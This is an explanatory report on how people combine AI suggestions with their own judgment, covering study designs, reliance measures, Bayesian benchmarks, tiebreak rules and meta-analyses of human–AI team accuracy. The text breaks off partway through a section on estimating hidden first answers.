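# AI suggestion first, human decision last: effects on accuracy, reliance and self-assessment

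## Who answers first and who decides

In AI-assisted decision making, a computer system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. Hospitals use it to read scans, and researchers have tried it on bail decisions, forensic face recognition and detecting fake consumer reviews. In some versions the person sees the proposal before answering, while in others they must answer first and may change their answer after seeing the proposal.

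In the experiment behind *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists made every decision, but they examined the mammograms with an AI system's output already on the screen. The system gave a score for the whole exam and marked the location and score of each finding on the image. Each radiologist rated the exam from 1 (no lesion) to 5 (definitely malignant) and decided whether to flag it as abnormal. If either of two readers flagged an exam, two radiologists discussed it.

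Suppose a radiologist reads a hundred exams this way. We can ask whether her decisions were more accurate than they would have been without the AI, whether she followed the AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong, and whether she knows how well she did. Doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. She might catch more cancers overall but accept a few false alarms that she would have dismissed alone, and she might think afterward that she had missed almost nothing.

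### The judge–advisor system

Psychologists studied this kind of arrangement long before most research on AI advice. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge–advisor system, in which an advisor offers an opinion and a judge has the final say. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that Sniezek and Buckley found this arrangement missing from earlier work. Research on groups had mostly looked at equal partners who settle on a joint verdict, and research on individuals left out other people altogether. A patient with a doctor's recommendation fits neither description, because two people take part but only one decides.

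In the usual experiment, the judge forms an opinion alone, receives advice and then gives a final judgment. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 studies, starting from 2006, where Bonaccio and Dalal's *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006) left off. In the laboratory studies they describe, participants likewise answer quantitative questions, see the answers of one or more anonymous peers and then revise their own. Participants usually can't choose whether to receive the advice.

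Often no advisor is present. Treffenstädt notes that in many of these experiments the judges see computer-generated numbers or answers from previous experiments. Replacing the advisor with an AI system therefore changes the procedure little, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes the two set-ups as very similar. The experiment in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used both humans and an AI model as advisors. Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women. They could see a first reader's marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The first reader was either another radiologist or the AI, and for half of the cases the four radiologists did not know which.

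According to Treffenstädt, one of the most robust findings about judges is that they discount advice in favour of their own opinion, even when the advice is a statistical forecast that outperforms them. But those judges had usually stated an opinion before receiving advice. Someone who sees an AI's answer first has no stated opinion to defend, so the discounting may not carry over. Merely asking people for a first opinion might also change how they use advice, a question that Himmelstein and Budescu examine in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*.

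### The designs, step by step

In a suggestion-first design, the question and the AI's answer appear together, and the person gives one final answer. For each question, the study records the AI's suggestion and the person's answer. A radiologist, for example, can study the image before she looks at the AI's marks, so she may well form her own view first. The study doesn't record that view, which makes her reliance on the AI harder to measure.

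A judgment-first design adds an initial step in which people answer before they see the AI's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) contains a typical example. Participants read a profile of a person, chose one of two possible predictions about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, as a check that they had read the explanation. Finally, they made another prediction and rated their confidence again. Researchers can then compare each participant's answers from before and after the advice.

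The suggestion-first design is more common than the judgment-first design. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviews 105 articles and identifies 131 interaction sequences in their procedures. Of these, 67 were suggestion-first and 28 were judgment-first; within healthcare, the counts were 14 and 4. In 81% of the suggestion-first sequences, the AI's answer came with additional information, such as an explanation or a confidence value.

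The proportions are reversed in research that measures whether people rely on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies and found that participants in 20 of them answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. Only four studies showed the suggestion first, often alongside the answer-first procedure. The best measurements of reliance therefore come mostly from people who had already committed to an answer, and applying them to people who had not takes some care.

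Some systems withhold the AI's answer until the person asks for it. The person sees the question and thinks about it before deciding whether to request help. Studies of these systems record the final answer and whether the person asked, and may also collect an answer from before the request. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* identifies requests in 25 sequences. In 14 sequences, people requested the AI's solution itself, and in only three of those could they finish the task without requesting it. In the other 11, they had to make the request, so it worked more like a delay before they saw the solution.

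Whether people see advice can also depend on whether the model disagrees with them. In the experiment in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants first decided every case on their own, then saw the model's advice and decided again only if the model disagreed. The researchers thought that confirming advice would be redundant, and in a pre-study nobody changed a decision that the advice confirmed, though the pre-study had only ten students. Participants knew the rule, so they could infer from the absence of advice that the model agreed with them, and that could make them more confident even if their answer stayed the same.

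In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) test an algorithm that offers advice only when it is likely to help the person deciding. In their large experiment, people made better decisions with this selective advice than with advice on a fixed schedule.

Any claim that AI helped needs a comparison with work done without it. In a no-AI condition, the person sees the question and gives one answer. Some studies use a separate group of people for this. Others have the same people work both ways, as in *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, where readers judged skeletal maturity from spine X-rays alone and then again with an AI's classification and a heatmap in view. The sessions were at least seven days apart to weaken readers' memory of the first. In the second session, readers gave a fresh answer with the AI's output in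 front of them instead of revising their earlier one, so this is not a judgment-first design, even though every reader answered alone first.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes removing the advice. A human and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a human still approves the final choice.

### What "sequential" means

Papers use different names for these designs, and the word "sequential" causes the most confusion. Raees and Papangelis use it for judgment-first procedures. So does *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of radiology studies, for tests in which doctors diagnosed an image alone and could then change their diagnosis with the AI's help. *More Isn't Always Better* uses it for several AIs that give advice one after another. *Beyond AI advice* mentions the risk of herding in "sequential" decision making, apparently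 meaning any process in which one party decides after seeing another's decision, which would include suggestion-first designs.

The term "concurrent" is a little more reliable, since it usually means that the person sees the AI's suggestion before answering. But in the radiology review, it also covers doctors who had diagnosed the same images earlier without AI and could not look back at those diagnoses.

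Radiologists have their own terms, which treat the AI as a reader of the scan. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, defines a concurrent reader as an AI whose results are available while the radiologist interprets the images. A second reader is used after the radiologist has read the scan. With an AI as first reader, the radiologist would only check the AI's results, and no system was licensed for this in clinical work at the time of the guide.

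The label "judge–advisor system" is also used in two ways. Some papers use it for the two roles, and others for the whole three-step procedure of first answer, advice and final answer. From here on, this report uses it for the roles. It also uses "suggestion-first" and "judgment-first" in place of the papers' own labels, including the "AI-first" and "human-first" of *From Evidence to Decision* (2024).

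| Design | Labels in research on human–AI interaction | Labels in radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion-first | AI-first, concurrent, one-step workflow | concurrent reader |
| Judgment-first | human-first, AI-follow, sequential, two-step workflow, update | second reader, sequential |
| Advice on request | request-driven, on demand | |

### The other terms, on a set of 20 questions

Take a medical student who looks at 20 X-rays and has to say for each whether a bone is broken. She works in a judgment-first design. Alone she gets 12 right, and the AI is right on 15. Her final score is 14, which is better than she did alone and one short of what she would have scored by copying the AI every time. Her 20 answers break down like this:

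| X-rays | Her first answer | AI's suggestion | Her final answer | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | right | right | right | agreement from the start |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance |
| 2 | wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |
| 1 | right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | disputed |

Overreliance means following the AI's suggestion when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting the suggestion when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following correct suggestions and rejecting incorrect ones. The last row is hard to classify because the student ends up with the AI's wrong answer but had already reached it by herself. Raees and Papangelis show that one scoring method counts this case as overreliance and another leaves it out.

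If she had seen the AI's suggestions first and given the same final answers, a researcher could tell that her answers matched the AI's on 17 of the 20 X-rays, but not how many of those matches were due to the suggestions.

Local confidence is a person's rating of how likely one particular answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely the level of confidence matches actual accuracy. Suppose the student's ratings for her final answers average 80%. She got 14 of 20 right, or 70%, so she was overconfident by ten percentage points.

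Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. If the student's confidence averaged 86% on her right answers and 66% on her wrong ones, her ratings would be too high overall but still useful, because the answers she rated lower would be more likely to be wrong. A classmate with the same score who rated every answer at 70% would be perfectly calibrated but have no sensitivity, because his ratings would not show which six answers were wrong.

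At the end, the student guesses that she got 17 of the 20 right. This is a global self-estimate, a person's estimate of their score over a whole set of items, and researchers call the study of its accuracy global metacognition. She got 14 right, so her signed error, the estimate minus the actual score, is plus three. Her absolute error, which ignores the sign, is three. Someone with the same score who guessed 11 would have a signed error of minus three and the same absolute error. Calibration also applies to global self-estimates, which can differ from local confidence. The student's average rating of 80% corresponds to 16 right answers, but she guessed 17.

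A phase is a stage of a study at which the researchers record answers or self-assessments. The *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* experiment had one phase with AI and one without, six weeks apart. In a study with three phases, the student might read one set of X-rays alone, a second with the AI and a third alone again, and estimate her score after each. Her second estimate is of her score with the AI's help, so the researchers would need her first and third estimates to learn how well she thinks she does without it.

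## How accurate the final decision is

### Combining a suggestion with one's own evidence

Suppose a doctor thinks a bone is broken and an AI system suggests it isn't. If we know how reliable each of them is, we can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate the chance that each is right.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% is the same as 4 to 1. When two sources are independent, their odds multiply, and if we take logarithms we can add them instead:

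*log-odds after both answers = log-odds before either + weight of the doctor's answer + weight of the AI's answer*

Each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how often the source answers "broken" when the bone is broken divided by how often it gives that answer when the bone is intact. For simplicity, this example assumes that half of the bones are broken and that each source is as accurate on broken bones as on intact ones. The log-odds then start at zero, and a source that is right with probability p has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), positive if it answers "broken" and negative if it answers "intact".

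If the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, their weights are 0.85 and 1.39. When both answer "broken", the sum is 0.85 + 1.39 ≈ 2.23, which means a 90% chance that the bone is broken. When the doctor answers "broken" and the AI "intact", the sum is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54, which means a 37% chance that it is broken, so the doctor should switch to the AI's answer.

By the same sum, she should switch every time they disagree, and her final accuracy will then be 80%, the same as the AI's. Her own reading affects how sure she should be, but it never changes the answer. To beat the AI, she needs the metacognitive sensitivity to tell which of her readings are better than the others. Suppose she sees half of the X-rays clearly and gets 90% of those right, and guesses on the other half and gets 50% right. Her average is still 70%, but a clear reading now has a weight of 2.20, more than the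 AI's 1.39, and a guess has a weight of zero. If she keeps her clear readings and takes the AI's answer for the rest, she will be right 85% of the time, more often than either of them alone.

Adding the weights is valid only if the doctor and the AI make errors independently. Once we know whether the bone is broken, an error by the doctor should not change the probability that the AI is also wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses this assumption as a baseline and describes it as an idealized setting in which neither party has seen the other's answer. But keeping the parties apart doesn't guarantee independence, because both could miss a faint fracture.

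If our doctor and AI make errors independently, both are wrong on 6% of X-rays (30% of 20%). Suppose some images are hard for both, which raises this to 15%, while the doctor still gets 70% right and the AI 80%. When they agree, they are now right 81% of the time instead of 90%, so the doctor's agreement adds almost nothing to the AI's answer. She can also catch fewer of the AI's errors, because she is right and the AI wrong on 5% of X-rays, down from 14%. If she still treated the AI's answer as independent of hers, she would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

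### How close people come to the Bayesian answer

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, ran two preregistered experiments, with 46 and 43 participants, to compare people's use of advice with the best possible use. Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, marked the direction in which some of the dots moved together, and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, marked a final direction, and were told the correct direction. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true direction, and a random guess had an 11% chance of being correct.

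The researchers simulated the advisers and tailored them to each participant. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and another was 20 points less. Two differed from the participant in average confidence, two had very high or zero metacognitive sensitivity, and one matched the participant on everything. Participants completed 54 trials with each adviser.

For the benchmark, the researchers built a Bayesian model that received the same information as the participant on every trial, including both answers, both confidence ratings and what the feedback had shown so far about each party. The model then calculated the most probable direction.

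Advice raised participants' average accuracy from 42% to 51% in the first experiment and from 43% to 53% in the second. The more accurate adviser helped most, with gains of 16 and 17 points, but participants would have been another 6 and 4 points more accurate if they had copied its answers. With this adviser, the Bayesian model would have been 12 points more accurate than participants in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Participants fell short of the model by 8 and 6 points with the adviser whose confidence was most informative, and by 4 points in both experiments with the adviser who matched them. With the less accurate adviser, they were about as accurate as the model. In the first experiment, the shortfall averaged about 4.6 points across the seven advisers, so participants got roughly two thirds of the available improvement.

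Participants fell short mainly because they didn't move far enough toward the adviser's answer. On average they moved 36% of the way in the first experiment and 35% in the second, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were, which would justify moving halfway. They moved further for more accurate advisers, but not far enough, and they also moved further for advisers who were merely more confident on average. They made far too little use of the adviser's confidence on individual trials.

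In the second experiment, the researchers showed participants their own and the adviser's accuracy, average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity before each block, in case they had not known how good their advisers were. Overall, participants came no closer to the best use of advice than in the first experiment, where they had already recognized that the more accurate adviser was better than they were.

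Gains also varied a lot between participants. The third of participants closest to the benchmark gained 13 points on average, while the third furthest from it gained between 0 and 2 points with most advisers and lost 4 with the inaccurate one. Participants with higher metacognitive sensitivity and less overconfidence tended to use advice better. The link with sensitivity held even after the researchers accounted for skill at the task.

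These results don't transfer directly to a diagnosis or a bail decision, where a person has to choose one of two options. Participants could choose a direction between two answers, which can be right when one answer is too far left and the other too far right.

### Four quantities that determine accuracy

In a two-option decision, a suggestion normally matters only when it contradicts the person's own answer, and then one of the two must be right. If people keep their answers whenever the AI agrees with them, four quantities determine how much the suggestion changes their accuracy:

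- **u** is the share of all cases in which the person is wrong and the AI is right.
- **v** is the share of all cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong.
- **a** is how often the person adopts the AI's answer when the AI is right and they are wrong.
- **b** is how often the person adopts the AI's answer when the AI is wrong and they are right.

The person corrects u × a of the cases and spoils v × b of them, so:

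*accuracy with the AI = accuracy alone + (u × a) − (v × b)*

The medical student with 20 X-rays got 12 right alone. The AI could have corrected seven of her answers, and she let it correct five. It could have spoiled four, and she let it spoil three. Her final score was therefore 12 + 5 − 3 = 14. The AI's own score follows from the same counts, as 12 + 7 − 4 = 15. (The rates a and b are close relatives of the reliance ratios that the next section defines.)

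Let u be the share of cases where the AI is right and the person would be wrong alone, and v the share where the AI is wrong and the person would be right alone. The person accepts the AI's suggestion in a fraction a of the first group and a fraction b of the second. They do better with the AI than alone if u × a is larger than v × b. To do better than the AI, they must correct its errors more often than they reject its correct suggestions, so v × (1 − b) must be larger than u × (1 − a). When the AI is more accurate than the person, u is larger than v, so the person has to be quite selective about which suggestions to reject.

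Campagner and colleagues looked for what they call synergy, in which the final decision is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI, in seven sets of clinical decisions. They found it in three. For spinal X-rays, clinicians alone were 79% accurate, the AI 78% and the final decisions 88%. The margins were smaller for colorectal lesions (77%, 73% and 80%) and ulcerative colitis (83%, 80% and 84%). In the other four sets, the final decisions were more accurate than the clinicians' first answers but less accurate than the AI. With heart traces, for example, clinicians alone were 59% accurate, the AI 70% and the final decisions 66%.

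The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but there may be another explanation. In their counts from the four studies where synergy failed, clinicians who were right adopted a wrong AI answer only 9% to 15% of the time, and those who were wrong adopted a correct one only 16% to 41% of the time. They were still overriding the AI, often when it was right. Rejecting its suggestions this way reduces accuracy more when the AI is better, because more of the suggestions are correct.

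The formula also has an exception. In the X-ray study, clinicians changed their answer in 26 of the 191 cases in which the AI agreed with them, 16 times from right to wrong and 10 times from wrong to right. In such data we have to add the wrong-to-right changes and subtract the right-to-wrong ones.

### Ten datasets and a second opinion

If people are poor at deciding when to accept an AI's suggestion, one option is to combine their answers with the AI's without showing them the suggestion. *Beyond AI advice*, by Julian Berger and colleagues, tests a method of this kind called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without advice.

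The researchers compared this rule with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, which contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Nobody in the datasets worked under the rule, so the researchers took the answers people had given without AI, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and calculated how often the rule would have produced the right answer.

The rule was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets. The pooled advantage was 4.45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27.

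| Task | AI accuracy | Person's own answer | Advantage of the rule, in points | Cases needing a tiebreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake videos | 78% | recorded just before the advice | 4.6 | 42% |
| Rearrest predictions | 67% | recorded just before the advice | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 83% | recorded just before the advice | 4.7 | 35% |
| Melanoma, 109 dermatologists | 80% | recorded in an earlier phase | 3.3 | 33% |
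| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | recorded in an earlier session | 2.2 | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | recorded in an earlier session | 1.1 | 25% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | inferred from a control group | 6.6 | 49% |
| News headlines | 52% | inferred from a control group | 3.0 | 48% |
| Book reviews | 84% | inferred from a control group | 2.2 | 22% |
| Beer reviews | 84% | inferred from a control group | 0.3 | 30% |

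For four of the ten (beer reviews, news headlines, the smaller skin dataset and the non-expert colonoscopies), the interval around the advantage includes zero. The 52% for headlines partly reflects how the researchers scored the AI, ChatGPT 3.5. It was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and they counted "unsure" as wrong.

The rule needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while advice needs only one. Part of the rule's advantage may therefore come from the additional human work. A hospital could limit this extra work by reserving its most experienced doctors for the tiebreaks. In the five studies where the same people worked with and without advice, a weak performer gained 17 points over advice when a strong performer broke the ties. When a weak performer broke the ties, everyone did 1 to 3.3 points worse than with advice.

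The rule also did worse than advice in some conditions where the AI explained its answer. Of 16 such conditions, the researchers count the rule as better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three losses all come from the hotel reviews, where people without help were right only 51% of the time, so their tie-breaking was little better than chance. Ten of the 11 wins are weak evidence that the rule beats explained advice. In three of them, people saw highlighted words or similar examples but not the AI's prediction, which the rule did use. In the other seven, the interval includes zero. The remaining win is on the melanoma dataset, where the rule was 3 points more accurate than explained advice.

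The datasets also differ in how well they show people's own opinions. Only three used a judgment-first design. In the melanoma and colonoscopy datasets, people first worked without AI and later answered afresh with it, after a gap of at least two weeks for the colonoscopies. Some of their apparent changes of mind may have occurred only because people don't always read the same image the same way twice. The same caution applies to the colorectal result that Campagner and colleagues report, which appears to come from the same colonoscopy experiment, with 21 endoscopists and 504 video clips.

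In the other four datasets, nobody gave both a first and a final answer to the same case, so the researchers estimated adoption by comparing an advised group with a control group. If 40% of the control group disagreed with the AI on a case and only 30% of the advised group did, disagreement was a quarter lower, so the adoption rate was 25%. If the whole control group agreed with the AI, the researchers set the rate to zero, although there was no disagreement to reduce. That would make people look more resistant to advice than they were.

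### Working through the averages

Across the ten datasets, the AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of cases, it was right and contradicted the person, who adopted its answer 34% of the time. In 13% of cases, it was wrong and contradicted the person, who adopted its answer 20% of the time.

The AI and the person were both right in 77 − 21 = 56% of cases, and only the person was right in another 13%, so people's accuracy without help was about 69%. With advice, they corrected a wrong answer in 21% × 34% = 7.1% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 13% × 20% = 2.6%. Their accuracy rose to about 73.5%, still below the AI's 77%.

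The accuracy of the tiebreak rule depends on how often the second person was right. The second person chose the AI's answer in 71% of cases where the AI was right and the first person wrong, but rejected it in only 47% of cases where the AI was wrong and the first person right. The rule's accuracy is therefore 56% + (21% × 71%) + (13% × 47%), or about 77%, the same as the AI alone.

The drop from 71% to 47% suggests that the cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too. The second person did much worse on the ties where the AI was wrong, even though the first person had been right on them, which might if anything make us expect them to be easier for people. *Beyond AI advice* also gives a formula for the rule's accuracy that assumes independent errors. With people at 69% and the AI at 77%, the formula gives 80.6%, about 3.5 points more than the observed rates do.

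On these averages, the rule beats advice by 3.5 points, less than the reported 4.45. The same paper also reports that the rule was on average 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. Weighting these differences by 77% and 23% gives the rule an advantage of 5.3 points, more than the reported figure.

Neither calculation can reproduce the reported effect, because the product of two averages is generally not the average of the products. Suppose that in one dataset the AI could correct 10% of answers and people accept 60% of these corrections, while in another it could correct 30% and people accept 20%. People correct 6% of their answers in both, but multiplying the averages, 20% and 40%, gives 8%. The published percentages are also rounded estimates from statistical models, and people sometimes change an answer that the AI agrees with. The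 worked example shows how advice improves accuracy, but the 4.45-point figure should come from the full data.

### Poor discrimination or too little trust

People could fail to benefit from advice because they can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, or because they reject too many suggestions of both kinds. Berger and colleagues separate these two explanations with signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people distinguish a signal from noise. They treat correct suggestions that contradict the person's own answer as the signal and incorrect ones as the noise.

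The method turns the two adoption rates into two new quantities:

*discrimination: d′ = z(a) − z(b)*

*response bias: c = −½ × [z(a) + z(b)]*

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Discrimination is zero if people adopt correct and incorrect suggestions equally often. Response bias is positive if they tend to reject suggestions and negative if they tend to accept them.

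With average adoption rates of 34% for correct suggestions and 20% for incorrect ones, d′ is about 0.43 and c is about 0.63. People could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones, and they leaned toward rejecting both. If they had no bias either way but were no better at judging suggestions, they would adopt about 58% of the correct ones and 42% of the incorrect ones, and their accuracy would rise from 73.5% to about 76%. With the same discrimination, their accuracy would peak at 77.5% if they accepted 91% of the correct suggestions and 82% of the incorrect ones, which is half a point more than they would get by copying the AI every time. If their willingness to accept suggestions stayed the same, their discrimination would have to more than double for their accuracy to reach 77%.

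For the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, people could have matched or beaten the tiebreak rule just by accepting more suggestions. For the book reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people 88%. There, people's response bias was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have helped.

The model correctly identified whether the rule or advice was more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. But the researchers estimated people's discrimination and bias from the same data, so this shows that the simplified formulas describe those datasets well but doesn't test them on new data.

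### What changes as the AI gets better

The AI systems in these datasets were right between 52% and 87% of the time. The effect of more accurate systems can be estimated for people who are right 69% of the time alone, if their adoption rates stay at 34% and 20% and their errors are independent of the AI's.

| AI alone | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Person with advice | Tiebreak rule |
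|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 69.8% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 51% | 72.2% | 77.6% |
| 77% | 60% | 73.9% | 80.6% |
| 90% | 80% | 77.1% | 86.1% |
| 95% | 90% | 78.3% | 88.3% |

For every 10 points that the AI's accuracy improves, the advised person's accuracy improves by only 2.4. Advised people are more accurate than both the AI alone and themselves unaided only when the AI is between about 57% and 73% accurate. The tiebreak rule beats the AI alone until the AI is about 83% accurate, though shared errors would lower that limit. Above the limit, both methods are less accurate than the AI alone.

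In practice, people don't adopt suggestions at a fixed rate. Zonca and colleagues' participants followed the more accurate adviser more closely, but not closely enough to match its accuracy. The selectivity needed to match an AI rises quickly as the AI becomes more accurate. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the person in our example would be wrong and the AI right in 27.9% of cases, and the reverse would happen in only 6.9%. If they rejected half of the AI's wrong suggestions in that 6.9%, they would still have to adopt at least 88% of the correct suggestions that contradicted them to do as well as the AI.

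### Results across many experiments

The best-known summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. To pool studies with different scales, it used Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and the two together scored 69%.

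*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes the more detailed results of the experiments from 2020 to 2023. Losses came in decision tasks and gains in content creation tasks. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better, as expected from the table above. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss, so it was unclear whether the problem was disappearing.

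Newer studies suggest that the earlier pattern holds for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second estimate is less certain because only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone. When the researchers removed eight unusual experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20.

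The comparison with the better party is also a little unfair to the combination, because researchers pick the better party after seeing the scores. When the person and the AI are about equally good, researchers end up picking whichever had better luck in that experiment. This probably exaggerates the combination's shortfall somewhat, though it is unlikely to matter much where the AI is far more accurate than the person.

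There are other reasons to be cautious about the new figures. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it checked and 83% of the decisions to include a paper. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when journals prefer to publish successes. The pooled results also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, so they can't show how many percentage points of accuracy a doctor would gain.

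Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone when the AI was stronger than the person. This fits the formula, since a stronger AI has more of the person's errors to correct and makes fewer of its own. Teams also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two alone. The researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, and studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, so they treat the benefit of dividing the work as an idea for future experiments.

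## How reliance on the suggestion is measured

To calculate the adoption rates in the previous section, we need to know what each person would have answered without the AI, which a suggestion-first design doesn't record. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, point out that when a person agrees with the AI, we therefore can't tell whether they followed the suggestion or reached the same answer alone.

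For example, the medical student with 20 X-rays took eight answers from the AI. A classmate who never looked at the suggestions could have given the same 20 answers, and both would have an agreement rate of 85%.

We can learn a little more from the disagreements. The student clearly didn't follow the AI's suggestion on the three X-rays where her final answer differed from it, and the AI was right on two of those. Whether rejecting two correct suggestions is a lot depends on how many of the 15 correct suggestions contradicted her own reading. We know from her first answers that seven did, but we wouldn't have those answers in a suggestion-first design.

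### The counts and the ratios

In a decision with two options, the first answer, the suggestion and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Each code below lists them in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Count | First answer | AI's suggestion | Final answer | The student's X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N111 | right | right | right | 8 |
| N110 | right | right | wrong | 0 |
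| N011 | wrong | right | right | 5 |
| N010 | wrong | right | wrong | 2 |
| N101 | right | wrong | right | 1 |
| N100 | right | wrong | wrong | 3 |
| N001 | wrong | wrong | right | 0 |
| N000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 |

Most measures of reliance are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | The student | Needs a first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | (N111 + N011 + N100 + N000) ÷ all cases | 17/20 = 85% | no |
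| Switch rate | (N011 + N100) ÷ (N011 + N010 + N100 + N101) | 8/11 = 73% | yes |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | (N011 + N101) ÷ (N011 + N010 + N100 + N101) | 6/11 = 55% | yes |
| Relative AI reliance | N011 ÷ (N011 + N010) | 5/7 = 71% | yes |
| Relative self-reliance | N101 ÷ (N101 + N100) | 1/4 = 25% | yes |

The switch rate is the share of contradicting suggestions that the person adopted, whether those suggestions were right or wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct suggestions that the person adopted after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person kept against a wrong suggestion. A person who relied on the AI perfectly would score 100% on both. In the accuracy formula of the previous section, *a* is relative AI reliance and *b* is one minus relative self-reliance.

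The student's 71% is less impressive alongside her other ratio, because she also gave up three of the four right answers that the AI contradicted. She was about as willing to adopt a wrong suggestion as a correct one.

Her 25% is also based on only four X-rays, and its 95% interval is about 1% to 81%. This problem is worse with accurate AI systems, because they make few errors for people to resist. In the previous section's example, where the AI is right 90% of the time, only about 7 cases in 100 would count toward relative self-reliance.

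Researchers also report "overreliance" as a percentage, and its value depends on what they divide by. The AI was wrong on five X-rays and the student ended up with its answer on four, so her rate is 80%. If we leave out the one she had already got wrong by herself, the rate is three out of four, or 75%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides by all 11 initial disagreements, so the rate is three out of 11, or 27%. For underreliance, the same three methods give 13%, 29% and 18%. Only the 80% and the 13% can be calculated without the student's first answers, and the 13% is so low mainly because she had already got eight of the 15 X-rays that the AI got right correct by herself.

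### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the suggestion. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

Suppose a doctor judges from an X-ray that a child's bones look 10 years old, the AI suggests 14, and the doctor settles on 11. She has moved one year of the four that separated her first estimate from the AI's, so her weight of advice is 1/4. It would have been zero if she had stayed at 10 and one if she had moved to 14. Participants in the experiments by Zonca and colleagues moved 36% of the way toward the adviser's answer, which is a weight of advice of 0.36.

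Many papers use the absolute values of the numerator and denominator. A doctor who moved from 10 to 9, away from the advice, would then also get 1/4, so the sign is worth keeping. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. It also doesn't show whether changing the answer was a good idea.

When people choose between categories, the weight of advice is one if a person switches to the AI's answer and zero if they keep their own answer when the AI disagrees. Its average across cases of disagreement is therefore the switch rate.

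### Estimating the hidden first answer

Tejeda and colleagues developed a statistical model to estimate reliance in a suggestion-first design. They asked 60 people recruited online to identify objects in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as chair, truck and cat. Each person saw 256 photographs, alternating between 48 with an AI's help and 16 without. When the AI was helping, a grid showed all 16 categories and shaded each one according to the probability the AI gave it. Participants chose a category, rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and then learned the right answer.

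The researchers trained three versions of the AI: one less accurate than people on average, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Each participant worked with one version and received no information about its accuracy.

The model starts from the photographs that people classified alone. It estimates the probability θ that a given person would get a given photograph right:

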